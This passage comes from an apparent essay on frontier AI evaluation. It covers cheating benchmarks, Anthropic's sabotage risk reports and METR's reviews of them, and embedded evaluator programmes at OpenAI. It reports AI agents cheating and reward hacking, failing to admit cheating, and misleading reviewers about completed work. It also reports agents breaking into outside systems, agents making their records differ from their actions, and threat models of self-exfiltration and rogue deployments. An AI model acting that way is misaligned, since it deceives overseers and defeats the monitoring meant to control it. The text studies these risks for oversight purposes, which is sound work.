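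The uncertainty is large too. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, and Fable's is probably similar because the two models have the same score. Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, but 25 scenarios are a small sample of what customers ask agents to do. These ranges are wide enough that Fable might cheat only slightly more often than Astra, although neither is likely to be close to Grok 4.7's 50.9%.

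Statistical intervals also leave out errors in deciding what counts as cheating. Researchers usually rely on people or language models to spot it, but Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants known loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. Asking the agent whether it cheated does not work well, because UK AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

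Sometimes the rule itself is unclear. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra to demonstrate its ability at chess, and it used a chess program without saying so in all 20 games. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own thinking, it used the program in none of five games. Five games are too few to rule out a rate of up to 45%, but the change is far too big to be luck. At least some of the apparent cheating in the original test was probably a misunderstanding, though the model's failure to mention the chess program is harder to excuse.

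Finally, a decision-maker needs to know what would reduce the cheating. Clearer instructions are easy to add, and Kouremetis (2026) tested them on 22 models and 23 hacking tasks in *Every Model Cheats*. The strictest instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall but made four of the models cheat more, so a developer would have to test them on its own model. For teams of agents, catching a cheat may not be enough. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. Hiding rejected work from the other agents might help more.

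An advisory note on Fable could then read as follows. The recommendation and the plan for a follow-up check are invented.

> In 25 test scenarios, Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, the same rate as Opus 5.5, which customers already have. The true rate on these scenarios is probably between 1% and 8%, and the rate in customers' work could be outside that range. For unattended coding, the most serious harm is damage to other people's files that the agent does not report. We do not know what share of the cheating was of this kind. Blocking deletions outside the customer's project would prevent the worst example we know of. We recommend releasing the model for single agents with this block in place. We have not tested teams of agents, so we recommend deciding about them after we do.

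This note takes about a minute to read, and most of it is not about the 4.1%. A note on Astra would start from a lower rate but leave the same questions about harm, teams and customers' work. Gray Swan cannot answer these questions for every developer, but it helps that an outside company runs the same test on everyone's models. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, according to Faisal, but pays for the public ones itself.

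### Building a risk report and a safety case

A note is enough for one finding, but a decision about a frontier model usually depends on dozens of findings. Risk reports and safety cases are two ways to combine them.

Anthropic builds its risk reports around threat models, descriptions of how a harm could come about. Its report on Claude Mythos Preview starts from what the company calls sabotage, in which an AI model uses extensive access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 divides this threat into eight pathways. These include the model deliberately doing poor safety research, planting weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models and copying itself out of the company's control.

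For each pathway, Anthropic lists the factors that make it less likely and estimates how strong they are. It also makes four claims about the model's goals and abilities that apply to every pathway. From these it concludes that the risk of catastrophe is "very low but not negligible". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the August 2026 report follows a similar sequence for each type of risk: the threat, the models it covers, what they can do, how they behave, the safeguards and the overall level of risk.

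A safety case starts with a top claim about a particular use, such as "this agent is safe enough to work unattended on a customer's code while the deletion block is on". It divides this into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. Here, the smaller claims might be that the agent rarely tries to delete other people's files, that the block stops it when it tries, and that customers cannot switch the block off by accident. The safety case also includes an argument that these claims together are enough to establish the top one.

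Critics can then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the step from one claim to another. A test in which the agent gets around the block by overwriting a file instead of deleting it would be a defeater for the second claim. The authors have to answer it, change the system or make a weaker claim. In a risk report, the same discovery might lead them to raise their estimate of the risk.

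Both formats are most useful when they identify the evidence on which the conclusion depends. METR criticised Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage report for not making clear which evidence would have changed the conclusion if the results had been different. METR classed this as a minor issue, but it seems more serious for a decision-maker, who may have only half an hour to read the report and needs to know which few pages to question.

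Companies' claims about risk are often too loose for outsiders to challenge. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that developers do not yet make structured, standard claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or disprove. Methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control are also unsettled. Anthropic's sabotage reports go further than most in stating claims that a reviewer can assess one at a time, and METR has reviewed them this way.

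### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

METR's first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critical review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and samples of data from its alignment tests. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions on which METR's conclusions would rest. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in ways that might make its written reasoning look misleadingly innocent.

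Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The error mattered because the company relied on people being able to read that reasoning and notice signs of bad intent. The mistake was apparently honest, and Anthropic might not have discovered it if nobody had asked a specific question.

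METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check whether they gave the same account. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. During the review, significant issues fell from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine, partly because Anthropic improved the report. METR agreed that the risk was very low.

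The review of the Opus 4.6 report took about three weeks. Anthropic shared its draft on 11 February 2026, answered more than two dozen questions, and sent a revised version on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* rates each claim separately for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and whether METR agrees. The ratings for the four general claims and the overall conclusion were:

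| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | Reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Its training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, consistent goals of its own | Sufficient | Agree |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under monitoring | Significant issues | Agree |
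| Overall, the risk of catastrophe is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agree |

Someone who read only the last row would miss several caveats. The assessment's failure to find dangerous goals is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden them, and METR was uncertain about that. METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the tests, and it knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. For example, in its own software tasks, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it cautions that it did not check the two models in identical ways.

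METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had originally said this was likely or already possible, and they changed their answers after someone followed up with them. METR did not know how the follow-up worked and worried that it had pressured them. Reporting "5 of 16, then 0 after follow-up" would have been much more informative than the technically correct "0 of 16".

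METR still agreed with the conclusion, and said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer can reasonably use that evidence, but the people who approved the release did not have it. METR's agreement in March therefore does not show that the case was equally strong when they decided.

METR judged the redactions by four criteria: how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. Anthropic attributed four of the five redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that some of the information in one passage could have been public. On balance,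 it found all five justified. This kind of review is valuable because ordinary readers cannot tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or the weakest part of the argument.

After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One objection had been that the company didn't make clear which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. METR (2026) published both versions of its review, with an appendix on the differences, so outsiders can see which objections the revision resolved. METR dropped other objections because of private explanations, which are harder for outsiders to assess. Anthropic also told METR that its tests of whether the model could secretly complete a harmful side task had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried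 that other experiments in the report had problems nobody had caught.

Besides criticising the evidence, METR suggested ways to reduce the risk. At the time, Anthropic monitored about 10% of its staff's use of the company's coding tool, and METR recommended raising that to close to 100%. A decision-maker could act on this recommendation without settling whether the model might have hidden goals.

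METR's sharpest disagreement came in a separate review, published in May, of how Anthropic's February risk report dealt with AI that automates research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR considered a survey about staff's use of the model to be little evidence of the overall risk, because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. The report's conclusion could still be true, but a conclusion that is probably true and poorly supported calls for a different response from a decision-maker than a well-supported one. It may justify an easy precaution or another month of research.

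### Access and polished documents

These reviews help to explain the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published after leading developers had committed to letting outside evaluators see their operations. METR had unusually good access in 2025, but the first answer it received about training was wrong, and it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models. Its access produced evidence only when METR used it to check something. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need the same access as employees. That may well be right, but a press release stating that evaluators had such access would not show what they examined or found.

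A clear, well-organised safety case used to be reasonable evidence that its authors understood the system, because it was hard to write one otherwise. AI has made it much easier to write one without that understanding. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that developers under pressure to move quickly will use AI to produce coherent documents that no person fully understands.

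Some evidence indicates that AI write-ups can mislead careful readers. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that convinced reviewers a task had been accomplished when it had not. This occasionally worked even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact type of cheating. These are one researcher's observations, not a measured rate, but they suggest a danger for safety documents. If a model helps write the case for its own release, the people checking that case rely partly on the honesty of the model they are assessing.

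The advice to present findings clearly could make decision-makers more likely to approve recommendations they don't understand. A short note with a firm recommendation is easy to approve, and an executive may feel well informed after reading it but be unable to answer questions about it. Longer documents don't solve the problem, since people may not read them. The developer would have to check whether the decision-maker has understood the findings.

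### Testing the decision-maker

Barrett and colleagues argue that a person deciding on deployment has to understand four things, which they call objects of understanding. The first is the safety justification, meaning the claims, arguments and evidence. The second is the system in its context, including who will use it and with what permissions. The third is the decision itself, which the person must understand well enough to be accountable for the outcome. The fourth is why the company has framed the decision as it did. For example, a meeting on whether to release the coding agent this week might never consider whether the agent needs permission to delete files.

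The company first writes down the basis for this understanding. It has to show that the argument is consistent and rests on evidence, and that it fits with what people outside the project know, or explain why it does not. It also has to list its simplifications and show that each is true enough for the decision. For example, treating the 300 test runs as independent would be harmless if the researchers had used 300 different tasks, but seriously misleading if they had used 25.

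The decision-maker then makes a personal statement, claiming that their understanding is sufficient for this decision. The statement covers all four objects, and for each one the person has to demonstrate five capabilities: to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. In the case of the coding agent, someone could test the head of product's grasp of the safety justification with questions like these:

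- **Explain:** Why do 300 clean runs not show that the agent never deletes other people's files?
- **Reason:** If customers use the agent five times as much as expected, what happens to the estimate of permanent losses?
- **Predict:** What would we see in the first week if the monitor were missing half of the deletions?
- **Challenge:** Which claim in the safety case is most likely to be wrong?
- **Revise:** If a customer reports a deletion on the second day, what would you change?

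The decision-maker also records what they do not understand and whether it matters, which is perhaps the most useful part. No executive will follow every technical detail, and they can reasonably rely on specialists for some of them. But if they write "I do not know how we checked that the model had not recognised the test", others can see the gap while there is still time to fill it.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two cases. One was a fictional robotics company considering an AI coding agent that might secretly pursue its own goals. The other was the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, chosen because the uncertainty and the stakes are so high. They found that they could apply the method to both, and that doing so led them to change the proposed decision, the system and the safety argument. If so, the method may be worth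 using even if nobody ever fails the test.

However, they devised the tests of understanding without trying them on any decision-makers. They worked through the robotics case by playing the roles themselves, and Bloomfield had helped develop both the method and the style of safety case it builds on. It is therefore unknown whether a busy executive would take part, whether the answers would show real understanding or just good coaching, or whether people who did well would make better decisions. Such a statement could also become another polished document, perhaps one an assistant drafts with AI.

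A developer could test some of this with a small experiment. It could give a dozen managers a safety case containing a deliberately planted serious flaw, have half of them go through the questions with a researcher first, and count how many in each group find the flaw before approving the release. With so few people, only a large difference would be convincing, but there is currently no evidence.

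## Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it relied mainly on written material the company was willing to send. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators usually work in the developer's offices. Embedded assessments began only in March 2026 and are the closest form of joint work between outside researchers and AI companies now in use.

Inspectors in nuclear power, banking, and food and drug manufacturing have long worked on site. Charnock and colleagues drew on those industries in their September paper on how AI companies could host evaluators.

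### What outsiders can learn from inside

Testers who reach a model through an external interface can study how it responds to them, but they cannot see what the company allows its own agents to do, which of the agents' actions it monitors, or whether anyone reads the alerts. OpenAI, for example, reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic escaped monitoring, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running during the cybersecurity evaluations in which its models broke into Hugging Face. Even if the overall figure was right, this gap in monitoring affected some of the company's riskiest work, and external testers could not have discovered it by questioning the model.

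Anthropic and Meta both ran hacking tests in environments that had internet access by mistake, and their models broke into other companies' systems. Part of the fault lay in the test set-up, so an outsider who examined only the models would have missed it.

Evaluators on site can also adjust their investigation more easily. They can ask an engineer why two documents disagree, sit in on a meeting, or request more records when the first set raises new questions. Employees may also tell them things in conversation that they have never raised with management. Charnock and colleagues list such disclosures among the risks to a company's confidential information, but they are one of the main reasons for a safety evaluator to work on site.

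Giving evaluators access on site may be safer for the company than giving them the same access remotely. Remote evaluators need credentials that work over the internet, and an attacker who stole them might be able to copy the model's weights or remove its safeguards. On site, the company can supply the computers, escort visitors and check what leaves the building. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its inspectors work in a lockable room and can read the relevant systems but not alter them. Outsiders could in principle work remotely with an employee's permissions. Charnock and colleagues expect them to learn more in the building, but that is still a guess because there have been so few assessments.

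### The first assessments

In the first embedded assessment, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Such tests have exposed weaknesses that the companies did not know about. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to more of its training and evaluations.

METR used findings from this pilot in a larger exercise covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (May 2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which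 confidential information it could disclose.

METR assessed whole companies instead of individual models, and designed the exercise to run at intervals regardless of model releases. This schedule suits decisions about internal use.

METR mainly asked whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them). METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the danger to grow substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

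The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements that had required METR to submit some of its reports for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

However, the companies kept other kinds of influence. Until a company approved the disclosure of its information, it could leave the exercise without a public announcement. The company with the worst results would have had the strongest reason to leave, and readers would have had no way to tell. Companies could also redact or anonymise anything confidential about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some supporting detail was removed without a note.

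METR also acknowledges that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected how readily it challenged redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for its openness, but another evaluator could have worked under the same terms without disclosing any of this.

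The second embedded assessment followed the Hugging Face break-in. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate how its agents had behaved. They had planned to spend two days on site but needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000 in model usage.

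Being there let the investigators ask how OpenAI had put the data together, and they requested a more complete set of transcripts when the first had limitations. But they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques that made the record differ from what they had done. Employee-level access would not have solved these last two problems, because OpenAI's employees relied on the same records.

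In September the companies' leaders promised much more. Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea. Anthropic reached an agreement with METR in October. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave.

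### Seven choices in designing an assessment

The first two assessments used whatever arrangements the parties could agree on at the time. Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that developers and evaluators should settle before an assessment starts.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three at a minimum, with other areas later |
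| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff or documents | From all three, with the access of employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; a flexible period; continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses; at intervals; after certain events; unannounced | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
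| What terms govern the work? | Access rights; information security; independence; legal protections | All four, settled in advance |
| What becomes public? | Nothing; the fact of the review; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody by a formal route; a senior employee; the board or a similar body; government | A senior employee, then the board; in time, government if both fail to act |

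They chose the three areas in the first row because these are central to the risks of internal use, feasible to examine now and hard to examine from outside. For monitoring, evaluators would check whether the company watches agents' important actions and whether someone reviews the alerts in time. Security controls matter when monitoring fails, so evaluators would also check whether agents have only the tools and permissions their tasks require. For alignment, they would look for deception and cheating throughout a model's life and assess whether current training methods are likely to keep working on more capable models.

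Outside evaluators could begin with gaps that the companies have disclosed. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its monitoring and that it isolates only some of its internal agents from other systems. There may be good reasons for these gaps, and an evaluator with access could check whether there are.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who assess similar risks, or as senior alignment researchers. If evaluators ask for more, the company should provide it or give a specific reason for refusing. Otherwise evaluators would have to draw conclusions from material the company had selected, and might not know what was missing.

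Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment because models, permissions and monitoring systems change constantly, so a finding can soon be out of date. Evaluators who stay can check that a repair still works three months later. They can also investigate an incident sooner, since they already know the systems and have the necessary agreements in place. Their presence would also reduce the need for unannounced visits. Where continuous assessment is not yet possible, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic visits of flexible length as a stopgap. One danger of continuous assessment is that evaluators who stay may come to see things as the staff do.

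Few organisations are qualified to do this work, and they may have to take people away from pre-release testing and research. Continuous assessment of several companies would make the shortage worse. Placing evaluators inside companies would probably still be worthwhile for risks that arise during training or internal use, but evaluators don't need to work inside a company to test whether a finished model helps with a cyberattack.

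Settling the terms in advance protects both sides. Developers worry that evaluators will find something embarrassing or legally damaging, and confidentiality agreements offer only limited protection. For example, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators should normally warn the developer about legal demands for disclosure and ask the court to protect sensitive material. As long as assessments are voluntary, a company that agrees to one takes on risks that its competitors can avoid by refusing.

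One of their suggestions for reassuring developers seems like a mistake. They say contracts could let a developer withdraw before evaluators publish their findings. This would recreate the silent exit from METR's spring exercise, and developers would be most tempted to use it when the findings were bad. A contract with such a clause should at least let the evaluators announce the withdrawal.

Charnock and colleagues want the published material to include enough detail for outsiders to judge the evidence, along with any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The evaluators would say whether any redactions were material to their conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and report on its progress. It could still reject a recommendation, but others could see that it had.

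For a deployment decision, the private route for raising concerns is more important than the public report. A quarterly report will not help if an evaluator discovers that agents can get around a safeguard two days before staff are due to start using a new model. Charnock and colleagues propose that a senior employee be formally accountable for reviewing findings, and that serious or unresolved ones go to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust normally receives a risk report only after executives have approved it, so an evaluator could warn it much earlier.

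### The fight over what evaluators can publish

In September, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the discussions.

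The companies feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

The fear is reasonable, because a training method can be very valuable and someone working in the office may learn about it without trying. But both measures have drawbacks. An engineer may be less willing to discuss doubts about a safety test while a colleague is listening. Evaluators limited to one company at a time would find it harder to compare companies, and Apollo's case for using outsiders rests partly on their ability to pool expertise across several.

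Trade secrets can also be the information readers need to judge a risk. Suppose evaluators discover that a company's method for making a model finish tasks faster has also taught it to avoid its monitors. The details of the method are both commercially valuable and evidence of the risk. If the company removes them, readers will learn that the evaluators are worried about training but won't be able to judge whether the worry is justified. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

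Other fields have ways to protect secrets during an inspection. In US patent cases, for instance, experts may read a company's source code on its own secured computers, under rules that forbid copying and require a log of every inspection. Such rules can stop documents from leaving the company, but they do not determine what evaluators may say about those documents. Some experts told Reuters that without agreed standards and legislation, AI companies could dictate how outsiders examine them.

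### Apollo's terms at OpenAI

Under an agreement with OpenAI, six people from Apollo Research are to work inside the company for four months. If all six work full time, that comes to about 100 person-weeks, compared with three for METR's pilot at Anthropic. Apollo says it wants to find out whether models try to subvert the methods used to align or control them or their successors.

The evaluators will test the four claims about subversion that Apollo proposed earlier. Apollo plans one public report on the incentives in training and another on tests, internal use and whether people could detect the reasoning behind subversion. Both reports will explain the methods and limitations and list any questions Apollo could not assess.

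For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected models and training checkpoints, including unreleased ones. It also promised relevant training data, test results, records of interventions in training, its monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged. Researchers would be available to explain the material, and OpenAI would provide the tools and computing power for Apollo's own tests. This access matches the four claims fairly well. For example, training records are relevant to the claim about incentives, and flagged behaviour to the claim about internal use. The restriction to selected models and checkpoints matters because the strength of a claim that models have never attempted subversion depends on how much of their activity Apollo can examine.

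Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's account of its publication terms with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence that supports a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo could therefore publish a critical conclusion without the supporting evidence, leaving readers to decide how far to trust its judgement. Apollo calls its right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

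The rule about employees is more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one of OpenAI's monitors was switched off for two weeks in October. If Apollo can see the monitor's logs and they show the gap, it can report the finding, subject to redactions. If it can't see the logs, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal but not what the engineer said.

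There is a good argument for some rule of this kind. Employees may be mistaken, evaluators may misunderstand them, and outsiders would find it hard to check a claim based on a chat over lunch. With an attestation, OpenAI also formally vouches for the information. But the rule makes conversations much less valuable if Apollo has little access to records, because it then has no other way to confirm what it hears.

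Apollo's contact with employees is limited too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves a list of people in advance. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An employee worried about a manager's decision may well stay silent under those conditions. OpenAI responds that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally.

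### METR, Transluce and Goodfire

The other three organisations have different assignments. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It will have access to checkpoints from that run, samples of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and records from misalignment monitoring. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a separate METR assessment of its monitors.

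Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, such as those for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, with access to several models, including at least one used only internally. They can also review selected tests, a large number of transcripts and some safety case documents. OpenAI can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

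Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to redactions, but it cannot publish results about internal-only models. The public will learn nothing from this pilot about those models, for which outside evidence is scarcest. But the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. Since the committee has the authority to delay a release, Transluce's work could influence a deployment decision even if the most important results remain secret, though outsiders would then have to trust the committee to act on them.

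Goodfire's researchers will study the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems fair.

By the standards of climate adaptation research, Goodfire has the best arrangement of the four, because it works directly with people who want its results and can act on them immediately. But it will probably also give outsiders the least independent evidence about whether OpenAI's safety claims are true. OpenAI may well need both practical help and independent checks, but calling both "embedded assessments" makes the programme sound more independent than parts of it are.

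### OpenAI's pledge and its terms

Many safety researchers think the November terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None of the four could read employees' internal Slack messages.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI later dismissed, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise". He may have a grievance, but he had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, so he knew how such access worked in practice.

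Lama Ahmad, who leads frontier assurance at OpenAI, says the company is giving outside evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen as the most important for assessing safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also says the programme fulfils its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that the announcement omitted Altman's stronger promise. He still welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the partners are credible.

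The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI's better defence is that the pilot is only a first phase. That defence has some support, because Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details.

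By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about how much access the agreement covered. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, accused OpenAI of treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" OpenAI had intended to give, and said the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions during the talks. Nightingale sided with Apollo, arguing in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough to assess the four claims.

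EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo might be able to say something about whether that part of training encouraged subversion, but it could say very little about what models have done during internal use or whether people would notice their reasoning. Chen called the access "initial", so OpenAI could still offer more, and the talks had not finished by 5 December.

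The outcome could affect more than this pilot. Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models and that the industry can invite outside organisations to do it instead. That argument holds only if those organisations get enough access to reach a conclusion. Apollo had kept the right to explain its working conditions, so the public heard about the disagreement within three weeks of the announcement. Under the terms of METR's spring exercise, a company could have withdrawn without anyone knowing.

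## Keeping researchers independent of the companies they advise

Publication terms like Apollo's protect what an evaluator writes at the end of an assessment, but the evaluator's judgement may have shifted long before then. OpenAI chose Apollo and will decide whether to invite it back. An AI company can influence researchers without ever asking them to change a conclusion. It can select outside researchers, pay them, control their future access, hire their staff, share investors with them or decide which questions count. It can also punish its own researchers for speaking to outsiders.

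### When to keep a distance

Most climate adaptation researchers recommend more contact with decision-makers, but some health researchers are warier. Oliver, Kothari and Mays (2019), in *The dark side of coproduction*, argue that joint work has costs its advocates rarely mention. Partners may press researchers to frame findings in a particular way, stop them from sharing unwelcome results, or use a study to justify a decision made long ago. Other people may then see researchers as just another lobby group. Oliver and colleagues based this list on their own experience and acknowledge that very few studies have evaluated how co-production works in practice.

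They suggest nine considerations for deciding how closely to collaborate. Six of them are especially relevant to a frontier AI company:

| Consideration | At a frontier AI company | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Will people contest the findings? | Probably, especially just before a launch | Distance |
| Are conflicts of interest hard to manage? | Yes, because the executives who use the findings also answer for the product's success | Distance |
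| Does the study ask whether to go ahead, or how? | Some studies ask whether a model is safe enough to release, and others ask which monitor works best | Distance for whether, joint work for how |
| Do both sides have enough time and expertise? | Often not, since deadlines are short and evaluators are few | Distance |
| Does the research depend on the organisation's cooperation? | Usually, because the company holds the model and the records | Joint work |
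| Is immediate use of the findings the main goal? | Usually | Joint work |

The answers conflict, but the third row suggests a way to divide the work. Some researchers can work closely with a company to build a better monitor, and others can then judge whether it is good enough. OpenAI currently follows roughly this division, with Goodfire helping to improve training and Transluce examining the company's alignment tests. Having one team do both would be riskier, because someone who has spent four months helping to design a monitor will be reluctant to report that it doesn't work. For much the same reason, US law bars accounting firms from selling several kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

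Oliver and colleagues would keep decision-makers at a distance from studies of whether something works only if the decision-makers were already strongly committed to acting on the result. AI companies have mostly not made that commitment. A researcher who keeps away from them may produce an independent answer that nobody uses, unless the company has agreed in advance what it will do about a bad result.

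In *Lost in the shadows*, Williams, Sarre and colleagues (2020) replied that Oliver and colleagues had mistaken bad practice for a flaw in co-production itself. In their view, many of the costs come from the way universities work, including insecure jobs, unrealistic timetables and an obsession with prestigious journals. They also object to using the term for almost any collaboration, and reserve it for research that shares power with patients, users of services and marginalised people. Such partners can rarely silence researchers, who more often ignore them. Williams and colleagues add that researchers have interests of their own, and that there are democratic reasons to involve people even without proof that it improves the research.

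Williams and colleagues defend working with patients well, but their argument offers little reassurance to someone working with an AI company. They concede that fears about researchers being co-opted or silenced can be legitimate when organisations work together, and they distinguish patients from partners with industrial or political interests. A company that controls the model, the data and the building is far from a marginalised partner. Their argument also raises the question of who is absent when executives and evaluators agree on a research agenda. Customers usually are, and so are companies such as Hugging Face.

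### Who picks the evaluator and who pays

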